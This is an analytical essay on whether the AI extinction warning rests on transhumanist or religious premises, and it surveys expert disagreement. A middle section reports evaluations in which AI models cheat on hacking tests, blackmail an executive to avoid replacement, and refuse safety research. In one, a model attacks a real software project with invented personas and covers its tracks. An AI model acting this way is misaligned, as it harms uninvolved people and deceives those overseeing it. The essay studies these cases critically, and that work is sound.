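If the good future requires superintelligence, then never building it is also a disaster. Bostrom's definition implies this, and he has now made a similar argument on behalf of people already alive. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) responds to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by noting that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" as well, since about 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal.

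His simplest model sets future generations aside. The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence cured ageing, everyone might face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out at about 1,400 more years. Suppose that launching it now carries a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, and that the only alternative is never to launch it. Launching increases life expectancy if

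(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97 percent.

This result depends on the hope of defeating ageing, which is as transhumanist as any premise in the debate. If success gave people *L* years of remaining life instead of the 40 they have now, the highest acceptable risk would be 1 − 40/*L*.

| Remaining life after success | Highest risk of universal death that still raises life expectancy |
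|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97% |
| 200 years | 80% |
| 60 years | 33% |
| 40 years (no gain) | 0% |

By this arithmetic, ordinary medical progress is enough to justify smaller gambles, such as a 5 percent risk in exchange for a little over two extra years of life each. This is a problem for anyone whose case for banning AI outright rests only on the life expectancy of people alive today. It is less of a problem for step 5, which calls for preventing the catastrophe, because people could do that by building AI later and more safely.

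Bostrom's later models allow for waiting. Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year. Under the simplest of his timing formulas, the best delay is then a little over nine years, after which a launch would still have about a 19 percent chance of killing everyone. By the argument in *Astronomical Waste*, that launch would be too early, because one more year of research would remove nearly two percentage points of risk, which is worth a delay of almost twenty million years. So the case for caution in Bostrom's work comes from longtermism, while the hope of living for centuries favors speed. He had already noted in 2003 that people who cared only about those now alive, and thought they might live to enjoy such a future, should put more weight on speed.

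Removing the hope of very long lives from Bostrom's 2026 calculation, and changing nothing else, would give more reason to worry about building AI soon. This counts against the claim that transhumanism lies behind the warning.

The calculation also has problems. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, and when he allows for this, the recommended delays get longer. He also points out that people's interests conflict, because the old and the sick have less to lose from an early launch than the young and healthy. Surgical patients consent to their operations, whereas a launch would put eight billion people at risk whether or not they consented. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

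Replying to critics of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said that he would not endorse its focus on existing people all things considered, and that he meant it as one component of a more complex view. The paper doesn't recommend a specific policy, but it summarizes its practical implications as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning moving quickly to the point where superintelligence is possible and then perhaps pausing before using it fully.

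*Calamity Theory*, a critique of the field from the humanities, objects more fundamentally to Bostrom's treatment of mortality itself as a problem to solve by becoming posthuman. It proposes improving how people live and die together instead. A reader who shares that attitude will give little weight to the 1,400 years, but still has every reason to mind if eight billion people die next year.

### Who counts as humanity

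People who say they want to save humanity from extinction can mean different things by "humanity". Ord includes any new kinds of moral agent that people give rise to. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" for *Homo sapiens* and for any descendants of at least comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. Torres points out that on definitions like these, an AI that killed everyone might itself count as humanity, in which case the killing would be a kind of genocide but not human extinction.

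*Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, by the philosopher Andrea Sauchelli, explains why writers use such broad definitions and what is wrong with them. If environmental damage changed our descendants so much that biologists classed them as a new species, but they still spoke some of our languages and appreciated our books, it would be odd to say that we had gone extinct. A good definition of "us" should therefore include such descendants but exclude a dangerous AI, and Sauchelli finds that writers on existential risk seldom explain how their definitions do this.

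Which successors would count as a continuation of humanity depends partly on what people are. If each of us is essentially a living organism, no computer program can be one of us, but if we are essentially minds, some future program might be. This part of the argument therefore depends on a theory of mind, though the question of whether an AI could kill the people who exist now does not.

In the Truthdig article *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, Torres accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of counting posthuman successors as humanity, hiding this from readers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and not really caring whether our species survives. In Torres's terms, the charge is that they object only to "final" extinction, in which nobody succeeds us, and not to "terminal" extinction, in which *Homo sapiens* dies out but leaves posthuman successors.

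Part of the charge is well supported. Torres quotes a 2024 report from their institute saying that failing to build smarter-than-human systems someday "would be tragic", and Bostrom also reads the two men as wanting superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. Torres also quotes Yudkowsky telling the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram that being replaced by a better organism doesn't concern him, and that his worry is "that the organism won't be better". In another conversation Torres quotes, Yudkowsky says he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to get godlike beings who care about each other and have fun, but adds that this isn't the choice people face.

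These remarks suggest that Yudkowsky would choose a good posthuman future over the survival of his own species if he had to. They don't show that he is indifferent to people dying. In one of the passages Torres quotes, he sees a case for letting existing people choose eternal youth without upgrading their brains, which would be pointless if he wanted them gone. The spoken remarks are all Yudkowsky's, so there is less evidence about Soares's views.

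Torres thinks the distinction makes little practical difference, because our species would disappear whether the superintelligence was under control or not. But our species could disappear because people are killed or because they gradually choose to become something else. On an equivalence view, the second is bad only if it involves suffering or early deaths, and it might involve neither. To object to a peaceful, voluntary succession, Torres needs either evidence that it wouldn't be voluntary or a further-loss view on which *Homo sapiens* matters for its own sake. Torres has some sympathy for such a view, calling it "humanism", and the Truthdig article says we should value our species "as an end in itself".

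The disputed definitions thus affect what people are trying to protect and what they would do if someone solved the alignment problem. Yudkowsky and Soares would then want to build superintelligence, while Torres, who favours a permanent ban, would still want to stop them. But the definitions don't change the forecast for an AI that nobody can control. In the same article, Torres agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that such an AI "would probably annihilate everyone on Earth by default", though Torres thinks nobody is close to building one.

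## What tests of AI systems add

Researchers have begun the empirical work on AI systems' goals that Gallow calls for. This work bears on whether developers can give an AI the goals they intend (step 2) and whether an AI will seek power as a means to other goals (step 3). People can check an experiment without holding any view about the posthuman future, so good experiments could support these steps regardless of anyone's worldview.

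### Cheating on hacking tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside the British government, measures how well AI models can break into computer systems. In a typical test, the model has to find a protected piece of data in a small simulated network while staying within set limits. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, reports that models cheated in all of its capability evaluations.

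*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports how often five models cheated in 475 runs each. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1 percent of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6 percent and GPT-5.5 in 11.4 percent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1 percent and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 percent. When AISI asked afterwards whether they had cheated, the models called their behaviour wrong less than half the time.

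AISI counted any shortcut that went outside the task's scope or broke an explicit rule, whether it was looking up an answer online or attacking a system, so the rates are a poor guide to how serious the cheating was. The differences among OpenAI's three models are small enough to be due to chance. But CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, has also found agents cheating on its evaluations, so the cheating probably isn't just a product of how AISI sets its tasks.

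This is roughly what Ngo and colleagues predicted, and it supports a modest version of step 2. A model that looks up the answer ignores the limits people set, but it is still pursuing the goal they gave it, or something close, rather than an unrelated goal such as making paperclips.

### Blackmail to avoid replacement

*Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, comes closer to step 3. They put 16 models in charge of email at an invented company. In the best-known scenario, the model reads that an executive plans to replace it that afternoon and that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96 percent of runs. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and any conflict between the model's goals and the company's, none of the models blackmailed anyone.

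That control makes it hard to dismiss the result as random bad behaviour. Still, 96 percent is not an estimate of what would happen in a real office. In Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, Lynch describes closing off the model's other options until the harmful one was the best left. He argues that this didn't amount to telling the model what to do, because it could always have decided to "accept being replaced". Both points seem right. The study found something models will do under pressure that people deliberately created.

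The models may also have noticed that the story was contrived, but Claude Opus 4 doesn't seem to have been merely playing along. It blackmailed the executive in about 55 percent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it wrote that it was in a test. However, the researchers didn't assign runs to the two groups, so something else may explain part of the gap.

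A less contrived test had a different result. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in a simulated AI company. In some scenarios, the model faced replacement. The researchers found no confirmed sabotage, although two of the Claude models often refused to help with the safety research at all. They acknowledge as a limitation that a model may recognise a test and behave accordingly. Even so, a strong and general drive to avoid replacement should have shown up somewhere in these results.

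### The attack on a real software project

The most serious case came from a test that wasn't designed to look for misalignment. In late July 2026, AISI was comparing two simulated networks by running seven models through them, 122 times in all. It had left the models' internet access on and switched off the filters that normally block misuse for hacking, to see the most the models could do.

On 28 July AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving the test system. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, they found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a public software project unrelated to the test. The model had then invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

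AISI counted 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, in 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that these occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs, or about one in five. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run out of 35.

A flawed set-up partly explains this behaviour. In several runs, mistaken instructions led the model to conclude that no permitted solution existed, and AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules. But the same behaviour also occurred in some runs with correct instructions. AISI also hadn't told the models to leave real people alone, because it wasn't clear that models with alignment training needed to be told.

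In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this case with accidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. He says the common failure was that nobody was monitoring the tests. Monitoring might well have stopped the attack, but the lack of it doesn't explain why a model that had been through alignment training started one. AISI (2026) counts respecting limits as part of alignment, and Anthropic called the episode "a serious failure of alignment".

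The test is relevant to step 3 because Mythos 5 acquired accounts, false identities and other people's trust while pursuing a flag in an exercise. These would help with many other goals too. The model also left behind accounts and instructions that agents in later runs found and used. In Thorstad's terms this is Goal Pursuit, because the system pursued useful means, but it falls far short of Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. The agents did not try to break out of the sealed environment or attack AISI's own systems, and AISI had ended every run within an hour of the alert.

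### The replays

In its reasoning, Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as simulated. If that was an honest mistake, the incident is better evidence of what the model knew than of its goals. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) set out to test whether the model really believed the people were simulated.

On long tasks, a model works from a summary of its work so far. The AISI team took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then let the model continue, while another program simulated the responses so that nothing touched the real internet. They did this 25 times at each of nine levels of added information, for 225 runs per model. Separately, they asked the model directly about the maintainer instead of letting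 it continue.

With about four statements added, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it continued the attack in every run. Preparing an attack counted as continuing it. When the summary also contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 continued it in 3 of 25 runs. So information about who would get hurt had no visible effect on its conduct, while an outright prohibition stopped the attack in most runs.

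When asked, Mythos 5 made the kind of moral judgement that Müller and Cannon think a broadly reasoning machine could make, but it continued the attack when left to its task. GPT-4o's sensible answer to Thorstad is therefore a poor guide to how a model will behave while working on a task.

Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the arguments Mythos 5 gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90 percent of its answers, it cited a settings file for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. In 12 percent, it cited the date being in 2026, although that was the actual year. The team listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that let the attack continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion allowed them to complete the task.

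The one-sidedness of the bad arguments is weaker evidence than it looks, because the maintainer was a real person and bad arguments on any question tend to support the false answer. Mythos 5 also made more bad arguments than less capable Claude models did, which is stronger evidence because a lack of ability can't explain it.

To see whether the incident was a fluke, the team also built 100 simulated hacking challenges and ran eight models through them two to five times each. In each challenge, the model could attack an unrelated third party as a way in.

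| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to the third party | Main reason in its reasoning when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
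| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to fail, so it might do worse where attacking is easier. Opus 5.5 mostly gave the right reason for holding back, but the newer Claude models were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in only 2 percent of runs. The team says it can't tell whether the improvement from Mythos 5 to its successors comes from better alignment or better recognition of tests. GPT-6 Astra's 32 percent is also hard to interpret, because in 89 percent of its runs it stated that the responses it was getting were fabricated.

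All of this concerns hacking exercises, where the task itself partly explains why a model would reason in terms of attack. The team also relied on another AI, Opus 5, to simulate the outside world and classify the results.

### Lessons from a chimp

A year before the incident, Christopher Summerfield and co-authors, also at AISI, had warned against taking this kind of research at face value. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares studies of "scheming" (an AI covertly pursuing its own goals) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Researchers who had grown fond of their animals reported remarkable conversations. When Herbert Terrace reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, he concluded that Nim had mostly been responding to his teachers' prompts.

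Summerfield and his co-authors find similar faults in the AI studies. They say too many rest on a striking anecdote, without a control condition or a clear hypothesis. Describing a model as "scheming" also attributes a human-like intention to it that the experiment hasn't established. They add that much of the work comes from a small, close-knit community that already expected powerful AI soon and feared it, so confirmation bias is a constant danger. In effect, these critics, who know the research from the inside, are alleging evidential dependence.

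Some researchers replied that the critique didn't apply to every study. Evan Hubinger, who worked on the blackmail experiment at Anthropic, wrote that his team had always emphasized that it was a stress test, not normal use. Transformer reports that he thinks researchers aren't necessarily to blame when others misread their results. That is a fair point, but it answers a complaint about publicity better than one about method.

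Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, quotes what the model wrote to the maintainer: "I don't think your warning is fair." That sentence is not evidence of wounded pride, although it can easily be read that way. The replays are much better evidence about the model's behaviour because they change one thing at a time and count the results. Järviniemi and colleagues use "motivated reasoning", which also sounds human, for a pattern that others could measure. They also concede that they can't verify whether a model's written reasoning reflects what drives its behaviour.

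An incident rate is useful only if it is calculated over cases that gave the system an occasion to misbehave. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for cases in which Claude had reached outside systems without permission. The search found four, all of which the company already knew about, and nothing else as severe. It didn't cover the AISI incident. Four in 481 million is a poor guide to how often Claude attacks when it has the chance, because only 9.2 million of the transcripts showed enough sign of internet access for a closer look, and most of those may have offered no occasion for an attack. AISI's test did offer one, and the rate there was nine in 43.

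The researchers' expectations shaped some results more than others. They heavily influenced the blackmail experiment, because Lynch's team deliberately looked for conditions that would produce harm. They can hardly explain the July incident, which came to light through a security alert during a test of hacking ability. AISI says the incident went beyond anything it had anticipated. Alexandra Souly and Robert Kirk, who worked on the replays, also published the study that found no sabotage, so they don't always find what a worried person would expect. Outsiders have limited evidence, because only a few researchers at AISI and Anthropic could analyse the unredacted transcripts. AISI is sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review.

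The worldview might also affect the results through the models' training data, which includes decades of fiction and argument about machines that refuse to be switched off. A model placed in a blackmail plot may simply continue the story in the usual way. The danger would be just as real, but the behaviour would be poor evidence for step 3, which predicts that an AI will resist being switched off because staying on is useful, regardless of its training data.

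The cheating rates and the replays give good grounds for thinking that current training doesn't reliably make models respect the limits people set. The evidence for that part of step 2 therefore no longer depends on the transhumanist worldview. The tests add less support for step 3. Models do sometimes acquire useful means that nobody authorised, but so far they have done so for small tasks, and the clearest case of a model resisting replacement comes from a scenario built to provoke it.

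### A low risk, for now

Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, in which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the claim was right. This was mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because safeguards or alignment training had made them safe. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

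The review was fairly light and relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. The company could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that it redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

Both sides of the wider argument can quote this verdict, but it does not resolve their disagreement. If a new cashier has no key to the vault, the bank manager knows that the money is safe tonight, but not whether the cashier is honest. Similarly, a low risk that rests on weak capabilities is no evidence of whether a more capable model would be safe or dangerous, since a lack of proof that a model is aligned is not proof that it is misaligned.

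Applying these results to stronger systems requires a further assumption about how behaviour changes as AI improves, and the evidence on that is mixed. In the simulated challenges, attacks became more common from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 and from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra, then nearly vanished in the Claude models released after Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of loss-of-control risk nascent, "to put it generously", and notes that it is hard to tell whether models do well on alignment tests only because training has taught them to game the tests. METR's review is reassuring only while the models remain weak, and METR later found that Anthropic's models were improving faster than before.

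## Surveys of experts and studies of how they argue

Experts who have read the same test results still disagree greatly about how dangerous AI is. People who accept the warning of existential risk should differ from those who reject it mainly in their values if the warning depends on transhumanist or religious premises, and mainly in what they expect to happen and why if it is an ordinary argument about a technology.

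### What podcast guests disagree about

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyse arguments about AI risk in 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews whose guests include well-known people on both sides. The models summarised what each guest had said about the risks, identified the guest's conclusions and listed the premises behind each one, adding any unstated premise that the argument needed. They then sorted the premises into facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. Anthropic's Claude and the Chinese model DeepSeek did each task separately, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 compared their answers and made the final decision.

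On existential risk, the models found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. The researchers paired each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one, leaving out pairs from the same speaker, which gave 9,182 pairs. They then used the models to check whether one person could hold both conclusions. The models classified 82 percent of the pairs as incompatible and searched those pairs for the particular claims on which the two arguments clashed. A clash counted as a root disagreement if settling some other clash would not resolve it.

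One pair is Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who both regard extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, so that engineers can add safeguards as they go. Yampolskiy thinks permanent control would require software that never has a bug. The models found seven disagreements between them. Four followed from a fifth, about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up. The other two underlying disagreements were whether good AI systems could stop rogue ones, and whether people's record of finding countermeasures to new technologies applies to a disaster that allows no second chance.

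| Type of premise | Example | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Good AI systems can be used to stop rogue ones | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | Superintelligence will emerge gradually | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Fact | Countermeasures have always followed new technologies | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value | Extinction is unacceptable | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definition | Claims that nobody can test are not science | about 5.5% | about 4% |

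The third column is the baseline. If the guests disagreed about every type of premise equally often, values would account for 16.6 percent of the root disagreements. They account for 11.1 percent, a third less, while forecasts account for more than twice their baseline share. Koçak and colleagues also found that, within a topic, optimists and pessimists use much the same mix of premises, so the pessimists don't rely more on values.

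The same method found a different pattern in the debate about AI companions, where clashes over values made up 33.4 percent of the total, compared with an expected 25.6 percent. In one pair, the maker of a companion chatbot reports that 80 percent of conversations make users feel better. Her opponent doesn't dispute the figure, but he prefers real human contact. The AI companion debate is small and the excess could be due to chance, but the example shows that the models can recognise a clash of values.

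These results count against the charge that the warning logically depends on unusual values, because the two sides seldom disagree about step 5. They are much less informative about evidential dependence. If someone expects a sudden takeover because they believe in the singularity, the data would record only their forecast. If a worldview is distorting people's judgement, the effects would show up in their forecasts and causal claims, which are what the guests disagree about most.

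The comparison also can't detect beliefs that both sides have in common. Torres thinks that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share a worldview, and if they do, it would not produce a clash between them. By the models' account, Andreessen dismisses the warning as "unfalsifiable religious speculation". The models traced his dispute with Yudkowsky to whether the warning makes testable claims and whether it contradicts itself. They classed the first question as factual and the second as causal, so in this case at least, the accusation of religion is a complaint about evidence.

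### How far to trust the result

People often leave their values unstated, and in this study the models had filled in 42.5 percent of the value premises. Koçak and colleagues reply that they counted these premises too, but that is only a partial answer, because the models added only what an argument needed to be coherent. If a guest fears AI because an approaching apocalypse gives life meaning, that motive is not a premise of the argument, so reconstructing the argument will not reveal it. Koçak and colleagues say that they analyse the reasoning people express, which may differ from the reasoning that led them to their opinions.

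The choice of podcast also matters, because its conversations tend towards science and technology and its host chooses the guests. Interviews with theologians and French essayists might well contain more disagreement about values. The study is still useful as a description of how prominent people argue in a technical setting, because critics say that the technical argument disguises transhumanist or religious premises.

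Two doctoral students checked the arguments that the models had extracted from 30 of the summaries. In the first round, one or both had doubts about 11 of 109 arguments. After the researchers revised the system, the students accepted 196 of 200 without reservation. But they worked from summaries that the models had written, so they could not have caught a misleading one. They also did not check the later step that produced the percentages in the table. In that step, Claude and DeepSeek both found a given clash on existential risk about 74 percent of the time, and when they did, they agreed on its type about 85 percent of the time. Random errors of that size are unlikely to have created the pattern, but a shared tendency to class disputes about values as disputes about causes could have exaggerated it.

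The boundary between the types is also unclear. The models classed Andreessen's demand for extraordinary proof as a value, although it is a standard of evidence. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme has no separate category for disagreements about what counts as evidence.

### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an eight-week project in April and May 2023 with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Both groups read background material, debated online and by video call, and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant spent 31.

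| Question | Median sceptic | Median worried participant |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant kinds of cognitive work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI has severe negative effects on humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

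The third row counts against the view that step 1 requires faith. The sceptics had joined the project because they doubted the danger, yet they were as sure as the worried group that AI would surpass people at nearly all such work this century. The groups disagreed about how soon AI would be far beyond human abilities, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond. Most of these disputes are about steps 2 and 4.

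Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Short-term forecasts don't explain much of it either. One of the best questions the participants found was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer was expected to close only about 5 percent of the gap.

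Koçak and colleagues cite this project as independent support for their view that the conflict isn't moral. They are right, but the institute also reported "more fundamental worldview differences". The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the fact that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often wiped out less intelligent ones, such as the large mammals of most continents. This group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. These differences concern history and method, not posthumans or salvation.

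A person's general trust in long arguments could be an irrelevant influence in Vavova's sense. But a reader of the institute's summary suggested a simpler explanation, that the worried group used theory because of the position it was defending. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so a sceptic can just point to the historical record, while anyone who expects a break with the past has to explain step by step why it will happen. If this explanation is right, the worried group might be as suspicious of long arguments on other subjects as anyone else.

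The assumption of slow change has failed badly at least once since 2023. Kestin and Soares (2026) point out in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that AI became good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade earlier than forecasters predicted in 2021. That doesn't make the worried group right about extinction, but it makes precedent a weaker reason for calm than it was in 2023.

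Both groups also seem to rely on their peers' opinions. For each group, one of the most informative questions was whether its own peers would change their minds. It is reasonable to defer to well-informed people, but if everyone in a group waits for the others to change their minds, the group can keep an opinion after the reasons for it no longer hold. The worried participants probably had many peers in common, because staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and other effective altruists had recommended them.

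### Two clusters of belief

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, most of them academics. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) About one in ten of those who received the questionnaire replied, and people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply.

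Their answers formed two clusters. People in one tended to think that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. Those in the other expected advanced AIs to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and thought that researchers should worry about catastrophic risks. Field calls these clusters worldviews, and they correlate with whether and when people want AGI built. On a scale of 1 to 5, those who wanted AGI soon gave the claim that people can always switch AI off an average rating of 3.4, while those who wanted nobody ever to build it gave it 1.8. Still, most of the statements that define the clusters are predictions about how AI will behave, close to steps 2 and 3, so a convincing experiment could move someone from one cluster to the other.

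The survey statement closest to a transhumanist belief was that some AIs, now or in the future, may be moral patients, meaning beings whose welfare matters for its own sake. Safety researchers agreed with it more than academics did, averaging 4.29 out of 5 compared with 3.29. This suggests that belief in the danger and openness to machine minds go together in the safety community. But apparently only seven safety researchers answered, since every average Field gives for them is a whole number of sevenths. If one of them had answered 1 instead of 5, their average would have been 3.71. Most of the safety researchers also came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge. Across the whole sample, 57 percent thought AIs might be moral patients, and this belief was only weakly related to whether people were worried.

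Field thinks much scepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature. The experts surveyed rated their familiarity with instrumental convergence on five levels, and 21 percent knew the idea well or fairly well, while 63 percent had never heard of it or had heard only the name. The remaining 16 percent must have known a little. So at least 37 percent had heard of it, and probably more, since the 63 percent includes those who had heard only the name. The paper's abstract mistakenly says that only 21 percent had heard of it.

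The correct figures are also relevant to step 3. Only 37 percent of the experts knew more than the name of the theory, but 51 percent agreed that self-preservation and control drives will emerge in advanced AIs. At least 14 percent therefore accepted something like the conclusion without having studied the argument that transhumanists developed for it. They may have got the idea from their own work or from films.

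The evidence that ignorance causes scepticism is weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated only weakly (−0.23) with thinking the risks overstated, accounting for about 5 percent of the variation. Worry could also lead to familiarity, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Field gave each participant a short text, usually a warning about AI or other technologies, and the texts barely changed anyone's mind.

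Neither Field nor Kestin and Soares asked about transhumanism, longtermism or religion. A direct test would be to ask a large sample of AI researchers about those beliefs and about each of the five steps, then check whether the believers gave higher probabilities than colleagues with the same expertise and knowledge of the evidence.

### Larger groups

In 2023, the research group AI Impacts ran the best-known survey of the field, with 2,778 AI researchers. Kestin and Soares report that the median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment was 5 percent, and the mean was 16.2 percent. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. AI has changed so much since then that the survey is now mainly of historical interest, but it showed that worry had spread well beyond the small circle that developed the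 argument.

In a 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute, 70 percent of American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It is unlikely that all of them are transhumanists. Agreeing with a statement commits respondents to nothing, though, and when Harvard undergraduates considered the same statement a year later, only about 40 percent agreed.

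Kestin and Soares provide newer figures from a much less representative group, people who chose to attend a talk Soares gave at Harvard in March 2026 about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. After the talk, Kestin raised objections in a discussion with Soares, and the audience asked questions. Eighty-nine attendees answered the same survey questions before and after the event. Their median estimate of the risk if companies developed AI largely unimpeded rose from about 50 percent to about 70 percent, though some may have felt they ought to agree with the speaker.

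The breakdown by prior familiarity is more revealing. Among people who had read or heard only a little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. An hour of talk can apparently change a newcomer's estimate a lot, while eight weeks of debate hardly changed the forecasters' estimates. A newcomer's estimate is therefore weak evidence about the risk, whether they learned of it from Soares or from a book that calls belief in it a religion.

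### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many critics add that talk of extinction distracts from harm that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) discusses a *Nature* editorial from 2023 that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", and a *Washington Post* article from a week later that quoted critics who thought the claims "sound closer to a religion than research". The two complaints often appear together but are independent, because a warning can distract people whether or not it is true. If this one does, that is a drawback to weigh against the benefits in step 5, but it doesn't affect the probability of steps 1 to 4.

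*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested for such distraction among 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines and short introductions that described AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated various risks.

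The headlines about extinction strengthened people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which participants in every group considered more likely than extinction. In the first experiment, that concern rose slightly. In the second, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This gives the critics some support, though the result fell just short of significance after correction for the number of tests. The third and largest experiment found no such effect.

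This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people forget about bias or lost jobs. But critics often worry more about ministers, regulators and funders, who have limited time and money. An experiment in which people read five headlines can't measure how a government would otherwise have used its officials' time.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) break that version of the claim into four supposed effects of talking about existential risk: more hype and investment, more influence for technology executives, more corporate talk about the future and more laws aimed at future AI. For each, they ask whether it has happened, whether the talk caused it and whether it would distract anyone. For example, investment in generative AI rose about eightfold to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains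 this better than talk of existential risk does. On legislation, they point out that the governor of California signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks.

The paper concludes that the claim that existential risk distracts from present harms is largely unsupported, but concedes that some distraction is possible. For example, money spent on removing bias from training data may do nothing to prevent an AI takeover. One of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. The paper cites selected laws rather than counting all the relevant ones. These examples show that governments can attend to both kinds of risk, but not whether they would have done more about present harms if nobody had mentioned extinction.

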